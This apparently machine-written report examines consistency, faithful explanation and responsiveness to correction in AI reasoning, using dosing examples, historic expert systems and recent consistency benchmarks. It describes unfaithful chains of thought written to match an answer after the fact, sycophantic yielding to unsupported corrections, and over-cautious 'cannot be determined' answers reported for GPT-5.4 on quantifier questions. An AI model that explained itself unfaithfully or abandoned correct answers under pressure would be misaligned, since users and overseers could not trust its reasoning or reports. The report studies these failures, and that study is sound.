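# Consistency, faithful explanation and correction as criteria for trustworthy AI reasoning

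## What do consistency, explained reasoning and correction mean for an AI system?

People who want to rely on an AI system's reasoning as well as its answers look for consistency, faithful explanation and responsiveness to correction. A consistent system gives answers that agree with one another. A system that explains itself faithfully states the steps that led to its answer, and one that responds well to correction changes an answer when given a good reason and otherwise keeps it. Each property is harder to test for than it sounds because a different property can look much like it from outside.

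This report mostly concerns language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and that answer questions by producing text piece by piece. Many of them write out intermediate steps before or alongside the answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of responses that received high rewards. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model is rewarded for a right answer even if the steps it wrote out played no part in producing it.

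### A worked example

Suppose a child weighs 44 lb and a hypothetical drug calls for 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. A kilogram is about 2.2 lb, so the child weighs about 20 kg and should get 20 × 15 = 300 mg. The exact conversion gives 299 mg, but the difference is too small to matter when measuring the dose. A model that overlooks the unit and reads the weight as 44 kg gets 44 × 15 = 660 mg, more than twice the right dose, even though its multiplication is correct.

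### Consistency and accuracy

A model is consistent when its answers agree on questions whose right answers are logically linked. A tester can check this on the dose problem by asking the question twice, once with the weight as 44 lb and once as 20 kg. A model that answers 660 mg the first time and 300 mg the second has contradicted itself. The tester can see this without knowing the right dose, because 44 lb and 20 kg are the same weight, but can't tell from the contradiction alone which answer is wrong.

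A model can be perfectly consistent and dangerously wrong, for example if it misreads "fifteen" as "fifty" and answers 1,000 mg in both units. Conflicting answers to the pair show that at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right. Consistency also requires the answer to change when the relevant facts change. If the weight goes up to 22 kg, the dose has to go up to 330 mg, so a model that still answers 300 mg is as inconsistent as one that gives different doses for the same weight.

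Contradictions of this sort can also occur without arithmetic. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) report an exchange in which ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. When they then asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it said there was no way to know.

### Faithful, plausible and valid steps

Suppose the model shows its working: "44 lb is about 20 kg. 20 × 15 = 300 mg." The second statement follows from the first and from the question, so the steps are valid. Most readers would find them convincing, so they are also plausible. They are faithful only if they reflect what produced the answer, and the model may not have reached 300 mg by converting the weight. It might have seen the same problem and its answer during training, or taken the figure from a note elsewhere in the prompt, and then written a conversion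 to match.

Testers can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. For example, they can change "20 kg" to "30 kg" in the model's text, let it continue from there, and see whether the dose rises from 300 mg to 450 mg. If the dose stays at 300 mg, the model probably didn't use the written conversion to calculate it, though it may instead have corrected the altered figure without saying so.

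An explanation can also be faithful but invalid. Suppose a question gives a child's weight as 44 lb, and a model reaches its answer by exactly the steps it writes down: "The child weighs 44 kg. 44 × 15 = 660 mg". The first step is invalid because 44 kg does not follow from 44 lb. This is still about the best explanation a wrong answer can have, because anyone who compares it with the question can find the error in seconds.

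*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about explaining the decisions of language-processing models, did much to shape the current distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. It illustrates why the distinction matters with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

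Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure its plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude answer keys written by people, because a key records how a person thinks the model should decide, while an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

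It is harder to state what a faithful explanation has to match. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, and instead picked out three assumptions behind the tests that researchers were using, without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly about them.
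- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The dose problem casts doubt on the first and third assumptions. One program could convert and multiply while another looked the child up in a table, and the two would agree on every dose. The contributions of weight and rate are not independent, since the dose is their product. The second assumption is more plausible, and it links faithfulness with consistency. If a model explains its dose for a 20 kg child by multiplication and its dose for a 21 kg child by citing a hospital guideline, there is reason to doubt at least one of the explanations.

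Jacovi and Goldberg also expected every method of explanation to fail somewhere. An explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes, and someone who looks hard enough will always find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the process. They therefore asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to say which tasks or kinds of input a method is faithful enough for. On that view, a single unfaithful chain of thought proves little about a model, and it matters much more how often its chains of thought are unfaithful and on what kinds of question.

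### Warranted updates and compliance

A test of correction needs at least two trials. In one, the model has answered 660 mg and the user points out that the weight was in pounds. The model should change its answer to 300 mg. In the other, the model has answered 300 mg and the user replies, "That's wrong, it should be 660 mg", without giving a reason. The model should keep its answer and, ideally, show the conversion again.

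A model that gives in to everybody passes the first trial, where the correction is valid, but fails the second, where it is wrong. Giving up a correct answer because someone objected without evidence is unsupported yielding. It is one form of what researchers call sycophancy, the wider tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A model that never changes its answer fails the first trial but would look steady to a tester who tried only wrong corrections.

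An update is warranted if the evidence available when the model changed its answer supported the change, whatever comes to light afterwards. Suppose the user writes, "I've looked at the chart again and it says 44 kg." Moving to 660 mg is then reasonable, even if the user turns out to have misread the chart. A model that switches from 660 mg to 300 mg merely because the user sounded annoyed has reached the right dose by giving in, and the next annoyed user could push it back to 660 mg.

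Some cases in between are harder. A pharmacist who says "660" without explanation has offered some evidence, because pharmacists are usually right about doses. It is much less clear how much weight a model should give to a claim of expertise it cannot check. With a dose this far from the arithmetic, the sensible response may be to ask about it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. People can misjudge trustworthiness by trusting too much or too little. A parent may trust an incorrect dose of 660 mg because the argument for it is neat, and a nurse may reject a correct dose of 300 mg because the system's last answer was bad.

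Explanations directly affect how much people trust a system, which makes them awkward evidence that the system is trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights the text supposedly behind each of its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely more on the correct answers and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. The example is deliberately extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and whether the answer is right will have the same effect, so users' better decisions do not show that explanations are faithful.

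But the users in this example really are better off, so someone who cares only about good decisions could reasonably ask why faithfulness should matter to them. Lenat and Marcus similarly concede that calculators and calendar apps lack almost all the capabilities they demand of a trustworthy general AI, and that this does no harm because people understand what such tools are good for. The demand for reasons is strongest when a system will attempt anything and its users cannot tell in advance where it will fail.

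### From printed rules to language models

People wanted programs that could explain their reasoning long before language models existed. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that identified the bacteria causing serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It stored its medical knowledge as about 600 if-then rules. For example, if an organism was round and its Gram stain was negative, one rule assigned a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that it was *Neisseria*.

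*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The program kept a record of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, and printed the relevant ones in English. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed the fact. A second WHY showed the larger goal that the rule served. HOW showed where an earlier fact had come from, and in one session the last explanation was "You said so", followed by the number of the question.

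These printouts came close to being faithful by construction, because the rules on the screen were the rules that the program ran. They were weaker at explaining the reasons for the rules. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to justify its rules, according to a later chapter on the program, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. Scott and colleagues justify the explanations on grounds of trust, opening with the argument that experts and laypeople are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

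Once experts could see the rules behind an answer, the next step was to let them correct those rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program Davis built to lead an expert from a wrong conclusion back to its cause. In the paper's worked session, MYCIN has wrongly named *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a possible cause of the infection. TEIRESIAS prints the rule responsible. The expert replies that the rule is sound but should not have applied, because it requires the organism's family to be unknown and MYCIN should have worked the family out. TEIRESIAS then prints the rules that might have established the family and marks the condition on which each one failed. The expert finds nothing wrong with those rules either, so a rule must be missing, and the expert types it in.

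Davis had deliberately created the fault by deleting that rule. TEIRESIAS could check that a new rule solved the current case, but it relied on the expert for the medicine. Because the corrections came from a recognised authority, the problem of refusing a wrong one rarely arose, whereas it arises constantly for a language model that anyone can contradict.

The largest project in this tradition is Cyc, for which a team wrote tens of millions of common-sense statements by hand over four decades. Doug Lenat, who led the project, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew on that experience to list sixteen capabilities that a general AI should have if people are to trust it where errors have serious consequences. Half are kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, inference to the best explanation, reasoning with words such as "every" and "some", reasoning about hopes, beliefs and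 possibilities, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. The others are explanation, revision of earlier beliefs, a model of what other people know, knowledge of its own knowledge, explicit ethics, enough speed, enough command of language and the physical world, and broad and deep knowledge.

Lenat and Marcus's list of requirements for trustworthy AI covers all three criteria, though unevenly. Explanation comes first, with a high standard: a user who keeps asking why should eventually reach first principles or accepted facts, and every piece of evidence along the way should have a known source. Revision is ninth, under the name "defeasibility". A trustworthy AI should take in new information, revise its earlier answers and, in critical uses, tell people when it retracts one. Noticing contradictions is only part of the second item, deduction. The twelfth item comes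 closest to refusing a bad correction, since it includes judging whether a source deserves trust and explaining a change of mind.

This is a considered argument, not an experimental finding. It comes from two critics of language models, one of whom had spent his career on the alternative, Cyc. They acknowledge that most of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so a chain of them amounts to a strong argument rather than a proof, and a long chain can still end in error. They proposed combining language models with systems like Cyc.

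A more recent rule-based system, s(CASP), is open-source and much simpler than Cyc. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer finds sets of conclusions that satisfy them all. Most such systems replace every variable in the rules with every possible value and then search the result, which is not much like how people reason. s(CASP) instead works backwards from the question through the rules that could answer it. In *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020) used this backward search to print the derivation as a tree of justifications and put it into ordinary language.

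Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, assess s(CASP) against Lenat and Marcus's list, to which they add reasoning about alternative possible worlds and detecting inconsistencies. In s(CASP), a programmer can state that nobody sits and stands at the same time, and the system will reject any conclusion that breaks the rule. By their own grading, s(CASP) meets nearly every item. They also grade deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models, and give it the top grade for revising beliefs because a language model produces a new answer when someone challenges it. Under the next item, arguments for and against, they criticise language models for giving in too easily when a user disagrees. They credit and criticise the same behaviour because the grade for revising beliefs does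 not distinguish a warranted update from compliance.

If a programmer gave s(CASP) the dosing rule and the conversion from pounds, the printed proof of 300 mg would include the conversion, because the program would have had to carry it out. But the proof doesn't verify the facts that s(CASP) starts from. Tudor and colleagues describe chatbots in which a language model translates the user's sentences into those facts. If the model turned 44 lb into 44 kg, s(CASP) would produce a valid proof of the wrong dose, 660 mg.

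Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tried to give language models some of what the rule-based programs had. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, addressed consistency with a memory that stored a model's answers and revised those that clashed. For explanation, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, designed a system to support each answer with premises that the model itself affirms. The same three researchers used it in TeachMe, the subject of *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (2022), which lets users correct the false belief behind a wrong answer. They cite TEIRESIAS as an early attempt at the same thing that had limited success. Tafjord and colleagues call a chain of reasoning faithful when the answer follows from it, which is closer to validity than to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by the word.

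## How is a model's consistency measured?

To test a model's consistency, researchers ask it at least two questions and compare the answers. The second question may repeat the first, reword it or ask something logically tied to it, and a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research since 2019 and found no agreed definition or standard measure. A claim that a model is "90% consistent" therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers varied and what they counted as agreement.

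### Repeating the same question

Suppose a model answers the dose question ten times, giving 300 mg eight times and 660 mg twice. One measure of consistency is the share of runs with the most common answer, here 80%. Another is the share of pairs of runs that agree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, of which 29 agree (28 pairs of 300s and one pair of 660s), or 64%. Answers are easy to compare when they are numbers or letters, which is why *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions. For longer answers, testers need a person or another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

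A model's answers vary partly because chance affects which words it produces. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw usually picks the next token. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, so Novikova and colleagues warn that repeated sampling at high temperatures can make a model look less consistent than it normally is.

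At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

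The order changes because servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. In September 2025, Horace He wrote on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that nearly all language-model services give varying outputs mainly because server load, and so batch size, changes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

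Rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model chooses when two are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one token changes, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may change too. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the number and type of processors changed both the outputs and the accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a small reasoning model working on competition mathematics had an instability score of 32.9 with a coarse 16-bit number format and 7.2 with a finer one.

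Operators can remove this source of variation by fixing the order of the sums, but this makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running language models. Repeated requests may still differ because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a system that searches the web or consults a memory may give the model different text each time the user types the same words.

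Variation between runs also affects the results of other consistency tests. If a model changes its answer to an identical question in 5% of runs, some of the changes that follow a rewording would have happened without it. Testers need to know this baseline rate before they can interpret the rate of change after rewording.

### Paraphrases

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tested whether models could answer a multiple-choice question equally well in three wordings: the original and two paraphrases by other language models. The answer options appeared in several shuffled orders, so each wording had its own accuracy. Choi took the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question, averaged it over all questions, and converted the average into a score called XParaCon:

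XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

The score rises by one each time the average spread halves. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 2.19, which means an average spread of about 22 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from Anthropic, scored 3.43, or about 9 points.

Choi kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had been inconsistent in a first round, answering some wordings correctly in every order of the options but not other wordings. Selecting questions this way makes the test more sensitive, but the spreads don't measure how often paraphrases cause trouble on ordinary questions. It also puts Llama-3.1-8B at a disadvantage against the other models.

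XParaCon measures whether a model is equally accurate on each wording, not whether it gives the same answer. A model that picked a different wrong option for each of the three wordings of every question would count as perfectly consistent, because its accuracy would be zero on all three and the spread would therefore be zero. Low accuracy can also inflate the score in less extreme cases. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B was right 34% of the time and scored 2.73, while Llama-3.1-8B was right 74% of the time and scored 1.92, although part of that gap may come from how Choi chose the questions.

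### Logically related questions

Two questions with different meanings can have linked answers, and Novikova and colleagues describe several such links. Under negation, a model that accepts a statement should reject its opposite. Under symmetry, swapping two inputs should not change the answer, for example when a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Under transitivity, a model that accepts "if X then Y" and "if Y then Z" should also accept "if X then Z". A tester can score a model on each link by counting how often its answers respect that link.

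Negation is hard to test fairly because the wording of a negated question can suggest an answer. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that the shop is open?" invites the listener to agree, so a tester may mistake a habit of agreeing for a failure of logic. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore uses pairs such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?", which push less towards one answer.

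Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a test called CRTBench around links of this kind. It has 350 families of five questions, 1,750 in all. Each family consists of a base question and four reformulations, and the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". One base question states that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Its reformulations are:

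- Contrapositive: the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The answer is still yes.
- Double negation: the tester asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet", and the right answer is again yes.
- Negation flip: the tester asks whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer changes to no.
- Passive voice: the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?", and the right answer is yes.

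Some families instead use one of two other reformulations. One applies De Morgan's laws, by which "not both A and B" means the same as "not A or not B". The other rewrites a quantifier, a word such as "all" or "some", so that "all are" might become "there is none that isn't". The families are split equally among seven kinds of reasoning, including syllogisms, nested negation and multi-step inference.

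For each model, Gu and Chen report base accuracy, the share of base questions it answers correctly, and family consistency, the share of families in which it answers all five versions correctly. They ran the models in April 2026. The fourth column below adds a calculation of the family consistency expected if a model answered all five versions independently, each with its base accuracy.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Expected if independent | Contrapositive | Double negation |
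|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 72.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 81.5% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69.2% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

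The last two columns give the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and that reformulation correctly.

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, has the widest gap. It answers 98.9% of base questions correctly, but gets all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. Some gap is inevitable, because one error in any version is enough to fail a family. But if the model had answered every version with 98.9% accuracy, at most 5.5% of families would contain an error, even if no two errors fell in the same family. The rest of the drop must come from reformulations that the model answers less accurately than the base question. The contrapositive causes most of it, while the passive voice, which changes the wording but not the logic, barely lowers accuracy (98.7%).

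In five of the seven rows, consistency is higher than it would be if errors were independent, because errors tend to cluster in the same families and a family with four wrong answers counts only once. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model built for reasoning, has the best result, at 96.9%.

The two GPT-5.4 models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, which is off by default. Turning it to high raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, but only because large changes cancelled out. Its family consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers. It answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions with high reasoning and to five without reasoning, and was wrong every time. Telling the models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini by only 1.4 points and didn't raise GPT-5.4 at all.

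Gu and Chen attribute the quantifier failures to excessive caution. GPT-5.4 didn't consistently apply a stricter logic than the answer key, which might otherwise have explained the failures. It gave the answer to 24 of the 50 base questions and to 90 reformulations of three kinds, which leaves only five cases for the remaining reformulation. So in at least 19 families, it called the base question undecidable but correctly answered another version.

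The exact scores warrant caution because Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand, without measuring whether independent annotators agreed. Some reformulations are awkward English, and a person might well answer "no" to the double negation about wet ground, meaning that the ground isn't dry. This ambiguity may explain some of GPT-5.4-mini's failures on double negation, which occurred in 15.4% of families. Ambiguity is less of a concern for the contrapositive, at least in the rain example, where the final question stays the same. Developers have also released stronger models since April 2026, so these figures are better evidence that accuracy and consistency can differ than of how much they differ now.

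### Agreement or correctness?

A more basic weakness of family consistency is that it requires correct answers. In the family about rain, the right answers are yes, yes, yes, no and yes. A model that answers no, no, no, yes and no is wrong every time but never contradicts itself, because all five answers fit a belief that the ground is dry. A model that gets only the double negation wrong does contradict itself, yet both models fail the family. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model has a stable false belief or no stable belief at all.

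An alternative is to ignore the answer key and count the families in which all five answers could be true together. This is much closer to what "consistency" means, but a model that is always wrong in the same way, like the one that misread "fifteen" as "fifty" in both units, would get a perfect score. So would a model that answered "cannot be determined" to everything, since that answer stays the same under negation.

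A tester needs both accuracy on each version of a question and plain agreement between the answers to tell a stable false belief from one that changes with the wording. These failures call for different remedies, since a stable false belief needs correction, while a model whose answer changes with the wording may already be right half the time.

### Changing the context

A model's answer should also survive irrelevant changes to the text around the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence in front of each question, on the same broad topic but with no bearing on the answer. In one case, a remark about tourists visiting an ancient castle precedes an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, and measured how far the two sets of answers differed. Their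 score, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is:

C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers 300 mg in 27 of 30 runs on the plain dose question and in 21 of 30 when a sentence about hospital food comes before it, and answers 660 mg in the rest. The share of 300 mg answers drops from 90% to 70%, so the distance is 0.2 and C3 is 0.8. Wu and colleagues use a more elaborate distance that also works for essays and computer code, but they found much the same pattern with a simpler one.

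C3 differs from plain repetition because a model can give the same answer each time it is asked and still change it when a stray sentence appears. Wu and colleagues tested how well C3, repetition and paraphrasing distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On arithmetic word problems, C3 scored 0.917, repetition 0.861 and paraphrasing 0.841. None of these measures was much use on high-school statistics, where C3 scored 0.597 and repetition 0.577.

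The statistics questions also show that models can be consistently wrong in practice. Wu and colleagues averaged results over 16 models and found a sizeable cluster of statistics questions with low accuracy and high C3, perhaps because the models shared a misconception. Other questions, especially in programming, had high accuracy and low C3, which might mean that models had memorised the answers. Across 26 models, newer ones tended to have higher C3 on the statistics questions, though even the strongest were not perfectly stable.

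### Probabilities

When a model gives probabilities, a tester can measure how inconsistent its answers are, as well as whether they are inconsistent at all. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's forecasts as prices and calculates how much a trader could win for certain by betting against the model. Philosophers and economists call a set of bets that wins whatever happens a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities break the laws of probability.

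Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader sells the model a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, and each ticket pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out $1.00 and keeps 20 cents whoever wins.

Paleka and colleagues use a subtler market in which the price moves as the trader trades. Moving the price of an event from *p* to *q* earns ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and ln((1−*q*)/(1−*p*)) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the election example, the trader moves both prices from 0.60 to 0.50. That loses 0.182 on the winner and gains 0.223 on the loser, for a certain profit of about 0.041. For a statement with probability *a* and its negation with probability *b*, the largest certain profit is:

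−2 ln(√(*a*(1−*b*)) + √((1−*a*)*b*))

The result is zero when *a* and *b* add to 1. For 0.50 and 0.60 it is about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off by 0.1, it is about 0.057. The heavier penalty makes sense because going from 1% to 11% changes a forecast far more than going from 50% to 60%.

Researchers applied the same idea to ten checks. For example, an event can't be more probable than another event it implies, and the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting websites and the paraphrase check on 56%.

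A forecaster who knows nothing can pass some checks, since answering 50% to every question passes both the negation and paraphrase checks. The checks also differ in how well they track accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Across models, errors on the conditional check had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score on two sets of questions. Errors on the negation check had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

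Checking one rule at a time can miss inconsistencies that involve many forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) search all of a model's forecasts for the combination of bets that guarantees a trader the largest profit, with the total stake capped at one dollar. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to its falling in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, so a trader who puts a third of a dollar on each of the three bets is certain to win about 1.1 cents. Without the cap, a trader could scale up any certain profit without limit, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes.

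Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 stock-date pairs, with every question in a fresh session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the profit tenfold, which fits what Wu and colleagues found about stray sentences. It is unclear whether a model's probabilities should agree across different roles, so *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as weather forecaster, for each set of questions.

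### Long conversations

Most of these tests put each question in a fresh session, but people often talk to a model for an hour. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested the effect of conversation length by asking the same yes-or-no questions at the start of a conversation or as the 6th, 11th, 16th or 21st turn. The effect differed among the three models tested and depended on the content of the earlier turns. Declines are clearer when a model has to keep following an instruction. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed even a single instruction less reliably as the conversation grew longer, and did much worse when users added several instructions along the way.

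A model's accuracy can also depend on how it receives information. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. The models did worse when the answer options were spread over several turns than when they saw all the options at once. Some of that loss comes from accepting wrong suggestions, which is as much a failure to resist bad corrections as a lapse in consistency.

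The most direct test of whether a model contradicts itself over many turns uses interactive storytelling. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models narrate 100 interactive stories based on film plots. Another model played a character who kept trying to skip ahead or get round the rules, for instance by claiming to have taken a key that the narrator had locked away. After each turn, an automatic checker compared the narrator's reply with a running list of established facts and plot rules, and ended the story at the first confirmed conflict. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, completed 20 turns without a confirmed conflict in only 42% of stories. Contradicting an established fact was the most common failure, ending between 40% and 68% of stories depending on the model.

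The player was deliberately difficult and the checker was a language model, so ordinary conversations probably go better. But even a small risk of conflict on each turn could produce this result. If the risk were constant, a 42% survival rate after 20 turns would mean a conflict on only about 4% of turns.

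## Does consistency make a model right, and can it be trained?

Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so a model's contradictions set a minimum for its error rate. If a model contradicts itself on 20% of pairs of equivalent questions, at least 10% of its answers across all the pairs are wrong. Consistency doesn't set a maximum for the error rate, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both questions in a pair.

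### Testing answers that nobody can check

A minimum error rate is most useful when nobody knows the right answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for rules that the right answers to several questions must satisfy, whatever those answers are. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, the tester knows before the tournament that at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

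Chess programs now play so much better than people that no human can check their individual judgements. But even a beginner knows that rotating the board doesn't change who is winning when there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Fluri and colleagues used this fact to test Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%), its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, so at least one score was off by more than 0.25.

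In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning a position from a master-level game and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Such blunders are rare, so random testing finds few. A search that targeted contradictions found up to nine times as many.

The same approach works where experts disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Few lawyers would say that a worse record should help a suspect get bail, even though they may disagree about who deserves it. However, a model that denied bail to everybody would pass this test, and Fluri and colleagues warn against trusting a model just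 because it passes.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to make a model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer. Suppose a model answers the dose question correctly, with 300 mg, in 60% of runs and answers 660 mg in the rest. The majority answer will be right 75% of the time with 11 runs and about 98% of the time with 101 runs. If the model instead answers 660 mg in 60% of runs, the majority answer will be right only 25% of the time with 11 runs and about 2% of the time with 101 runs.

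The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the errors are scattered. If 40% of runs give the correct dose of 300 mg and the other 60% are spread evenly over twenty wrong doses, 300 mg will almost always come first. Voting therefore corrects random arithmetic slips well, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer each time. On the statistics questions where Wu and colleagues found low accuracy and high consistency, voting would mostly entrench the errors.

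Voting on one question at a time can also create contradictions. Suppose three runs answer three linked questions as follows:

| | Is a sparrow a bird? | Do birds have feet? | Do sparrows have feet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Run 2 | yes | no | no |
| Run 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each run is coherent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it affects committees and courts as well as models.

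Voting also doesn't help much when a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. Fluri and colleagues repeated identical forecasting questions to see how much of the disagreement between paraphrases came from chance. Randomness explained less than 20% of the large disagreements, so most would remain after a vote among repeated answers to each wording.

### Repairing answers with a solver

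Macaw, a question-answering model, answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but also that sparrows do not have feet. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use this as an example of a broken chain of implications in their survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*. Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank to repair such contradictions in Macaw's answers.

BeliefBank stores each answer with the model's confidence in it. People supply the rules that link the answers, and each rule has a weight. A program called a solver then searches for the combination of true and false labels for the answers that has the lowest total penalty. Each flipped answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and each broken rule adds a penalty equal to its weight. Low-confidence answers are the most likely to change, but the solver will leave a rule broken if every way of repairing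 it would add a larger penalty.

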